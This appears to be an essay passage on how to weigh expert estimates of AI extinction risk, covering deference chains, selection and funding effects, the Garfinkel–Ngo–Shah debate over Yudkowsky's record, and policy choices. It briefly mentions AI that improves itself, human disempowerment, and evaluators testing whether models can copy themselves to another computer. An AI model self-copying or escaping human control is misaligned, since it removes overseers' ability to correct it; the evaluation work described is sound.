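In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) noticed that many people could state their timelines but few said how they had arrived at them. He suspects that if most of them had copied somebody, everyone may be treating everyone else's view as independent when all the knowledge comes from perhaps ten people. He worries, among other things, that this makes people overconfident.

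All-things-considered views cause this even when everyone is honest and careful. Suppose Ada has studied the arguments and reached 30%. Three friends who have not studied them would each say 2%, but they respect Ada, so each takes the average of 2% and 30% and says 16%. A newcomer asks all four and averages the answers:

$$\frac{30+16+16+16}{4}=19.5\%.$$

The average of their independent impressions is only 9%. Ada's opinion should have had a quarter of the weight in the newcomer's average, but it got five-eighths because the other three answers also included it. If Ada had been the optimist, the same process would have pulled the average down. Hinton's lower figure is a real example of this problem, since it already includes his colleagues' opinions. People could avoid it by giving both numbers, or at least by saying whom they are deferring to, as Clarke suggests.

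### Selection, money and social pressure

Even if safety researchers reach their estimates independently, their average may be higher than that of other AI researchers because worried people are more likely to go into safety work. Suppose that among 1,000 young AI researchers, 800 put p(doom) at 2% and 200 put it at 30%, for a mean of 7.6%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second go into safety work, that makes 8 people from the first and 20 from the second. The mean among these 28 safety researchers is 22%, almost three times the original mean, although nobody has lied or been persuaded of anything.

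Some people reply that selection also affects forecasters, because those who become worried about AI might leave for safety work, which would lower the average among those who remain. This is possible, but in the example the 972 researchers who stay out of safety work have a mean of 7.2%, close to the original 7.6%. Selection has a much larger effect on a small field that people join because of their beliefs than on the large population they come from. Superforecasters are a smaller group, so departures could matter more there, but only if many of the worried ones had left.

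A reader who knew that worried people were ten times more likely to join the safety field could correct for the effect, but readers don't know the real ratio, and the correction depends on it. In the example, the field's mean would be 14% if worried people were three times more likely to join, and about 27% if they were thirty times more likely. A high average among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that studying the subject makes people worried, though the example doesn't show which group of researchers is right.

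Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the Samotsvety team, raised a related concern in a January 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He still considers the risk important, but he distrusts very high estimates, partly because people are more likely to discover and pass on arguments for worrying than arguments against it. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side. Dozens of people are paid to look for reasons to worry, and they find 15. The sceptics lose interest after an afternoon and find three. A newcomer who reads everything with an open mind will think the worried side has a much stronger case. This is hard to correct because people who read the case for doom and find it weak have little reason to write about it or stay in the field.

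Sempere was also worried about social pressure, which could influence estimates without anyone being dishonest. A student who gets interested in AI risk may find that the people she most admires, who also offer fellowships and jobs, say 50%. Saying 1% might feel like telling them they have wasted their careers. If she raises her estimate to fit in, she may later remember only the arguments that persuaded her.

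There is also pressure to give low estimates. A researcher may give a low number because she doesn't want to sound like a crank, as one safety researcher caught himself doing in conversation. Staff at AI companies could lose a lot of money if governments took a high p(doom) seriously. And some machine-learning researchers give low estimates without having looked at the arguments, so their numbers are independent of Yudkowsky's but not very informative.

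Evidence from medicine suggests that funding can strongly influence a study's conclusions. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Nobody has a comparable figure for p(doom), and people disagree about whether money pushes the estimates up or down. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post either as a terrible blunder by Anthropic or as "fear marketing" before the company sells shares to the public. The first theory assumes that a frightening number hurts the company, and the second assumes that it helps. If a theory about motives could explain a high number and a low one equally well, it isn't a reason to discount either.

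More useful evidence comes from people whose views selection doesn't explain so easily. Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, so he didn't take the job out of fear of AI. But the public heard from him because he resigned, and colleagues who think the risk is tiny had no reason to post anything. According to International Business Times, his former colleague Samuel Marks says concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies. Senior staff may know more, or they may just have less to fear from speaking openly.

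People who have changed their minds about AI risk may be even better evidence. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argues that a pioneer's early confidence may only mean that he was more confident than the evidence justified. Someone who first dismissed the risk and later took it seriously has at least shown that she can change her mind. Garfinkel's example is Karnofsky, who publicly played down AI risk, later took it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. A safety researcher who publicly became much less worried would deserve the same attention.

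### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel wrote his essay because he thought some people, especially newcomers, were deferring too much to Yudkowsky and becoming more frightened than they needed to be. He accepts that Yudkowsky did more than almost anybody to develop the case for AI risk and has probably thought about it for longer than anyone else. But he argues that Yudkowsky's estimates should get no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have spent a long time on the subject. (He also notes that Yudkowsky has never asked for deference and has often warned against it.)

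He bases this on Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers having a deep insight and creating "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then improve itself and rapidly transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much computing power and data AI would need, and progress since then has fitted Hanson's view better.

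Garfinkel says he picked these examples because they look bad, and that a full survey would be more favorable. The first two are clear failures, and the nanotechnology example is uncomfortably similar to Yudkowsky's present view, since in both cases he was very confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The third is less clear. The 2008 picture assumed far too little computing power, but it also involved AI that improves itself, which is what Hubinger fears now.

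Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the essay used a bad method. In his view, anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and people with clean records have often never claimed anything important. He also thinks that judging people by a list of their misses favours those who say what everyone around them already thinks. Newcomers who defer to those people are deferring to people who defer to others, and they overlook the few original thinkers. He agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but after correcting for that, he would still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight.

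As evidence, Ngo points out that effective altruists have moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the past decade. This argument is weak if Garfinkel is right about deference, because a community that defers to one man will move towards his views whether or not he is right.

Garfinkel responds to the rest by arguing that Yudkowsky can be an unusually original thinker without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. This seems right, and it means that he and Ngo are partly addressing different questions, since Ngo is mostly asking whose ideas to study and Garfinkel is asking whose estimate to use.

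They also disagree about how much the number matters. Ngo thinks that for most grants in a field as uncertain as AI alignment, it makes little difference whether Yudkowsky's credences are twice as high as they should be. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of biosecurity, the prevention of engineered and natural plagues. If AI will kill everyone anyway, saving humanity from a plague achieves nothing in the long run, so the value of that work is proportional to the chance that AI doesn't:

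$$\text{value}\propto 1-p(\text{doom}).$$

Raising p(doom) from 10% to 20% lowers the value of the work by only about a ninth. Raising it from 50% to 99% lowers the value by a factor of 50. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand as Yudkowsky's, the work would be worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be without AI. Shah later became less sure that Yudkowsky believed this figure. For donors choosing between causes, the decision whether to accept a near-certain p(doom) therefore matters much more than the choice between 10% and 20%.

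Ngo and Shah ended up closer to agreement. Ngo proposed working out what each outlook would recommend and finding a compromise among the recommendations, instead of averaging probabilities. Shah thought this was reasonable, but pointed out that a person would still have to choose the weights. Someone who cut Yudkowsky's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of their resources.

In his reflections on the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly defended his claim about exactly how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, and that one of his examples might be unfair. He still thinks the record shows a strong tendency towards dramatic overconfidence. His narrower conclusion, that people shouldn't adopt a p(doom) near 100% merely because Yudkowsky holds it, is persuasive. That doesn't mean they should adopt Garfinkel's own estimate, which was in the low to middle single digits. He says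 he is making no claim about whether his own record is better.

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

It is unclear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. If this applies to AI, knowing how to train a neural network may not make somebody's p(doom) any better than a thoughtful outsider's. But the AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, which suggests that their knowledge helped with those forecasts.

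Forecasting scores are a limited guide to who can predict rare disasters. Suppose a terrible pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another always says 0%. There is a 67% chance that no such pandemic happens in 20 years, in which case the forecaster who said 0% gets the better score. Scores on short-term questions also can't show whether the habits that win tournaments, such as expecting things to change slowly, would help in forecasting AI risk. Those habits could be disastrous if AI changes things fast, or they could be exactly what forecasters need to resist an exciting story about the future.

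A reader could defer to each group on what it knows best, but the result would depend almost entirely on whom they trust about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster. Using the superforecasters' medians for the first four of Carlsmith's six premises and Carlsmith's own figures for the last two, disempowerment and catastrophe, gives a risk of about 4%. Using Carlsmith's figures for the first four and the superforecasters' for the last two gives about 0.3%. Neither training neural networks nor winning forecasting tournaments is obviously relevant experience for judging the chances of recovery. People who have studied wars, epidemics and the collapse of states might know more, but newspapers rarely report their estimates of p(doom).

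Mixing figures from different people may also produce a combination that nobody believes. Carlsmith chose his 40% for disempowerment while picturing a world in which his earlier premises had come true, so someone who pictures a different kind of failure can't simply borrow it. Ngo prefers to defer to a whole outlook because a person's answers to different questions depend on one another.

### Deferring about attention and deferring about a number

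Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether AI risk deserves her attention. The hypothetical $10 billion programme of safety research was worth its cost at any p(doom) above 0.0125%. If selection and copying had inflated a 10% estimate a hundredfold, the true figure of 0.1% would still justify the research. A layperson can therefore defer to the experts on whether the subject is serious without deciding whose estimate is right.

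The ten-year halt was worthwhile only if the probability of doom was above 10%, so she would have to choose between experts who say 3% and experts who say 30%, with no track record to show which group is more reliable. For a choice like this, a leading researcher's word is a poor reason to favor either side.

The bills before Congress in September 2026 differ in much the same way. The Indian Express reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill would make developers work with government experts to test their models. A senator could vote for it because she thinks a serious accident is possible. A ban on superintelligence would do far more harm if the worriers are wrong, so she would need a much better idea of how likely they are to be right before voting for it. She could reasonably hold a hearing because of Hubinger's post, but she shouldn't vote for the ban because of the post alone, or against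 it because Trump is unconcerned.

At the hearing she can treat the researchers as advisers instead of authorities, giving more weight to their evidence than to their conclusions and asking what would change those conclusions. If Hubinger and a sceptic both testified, she could find out whether their disagreement is about when superintelligence will arrive, whether it would obey people, or whether people could stop it.

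Garfinkel would say that this is too easy, because people in his field accepted long ago that AI risk deserves attention and now need a probability. A funder dividing a fixed budget between AI and pandemics has to rely on one, even if she never writes it down. If she has no time to study the arguments, she has to defer to others on the number. She can still check that the estimates she uses cover the same event by the same date, ask for independent impressions, and give ten people who learned from the same teacher little more weight than one person. She should also expect another equally careful funder to reach a figure several times higher or lower.

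She can defer with more confidence on narrower questions. Evaluators can test whether today's models can copy themselves to another computer, and their methods can build a track record. If METR reported that a model could do it, she would have a good reason to believe the report without repeating the experiment. She would still have to judge, alone or with advisers, how much that ability raises the risk of extinction.
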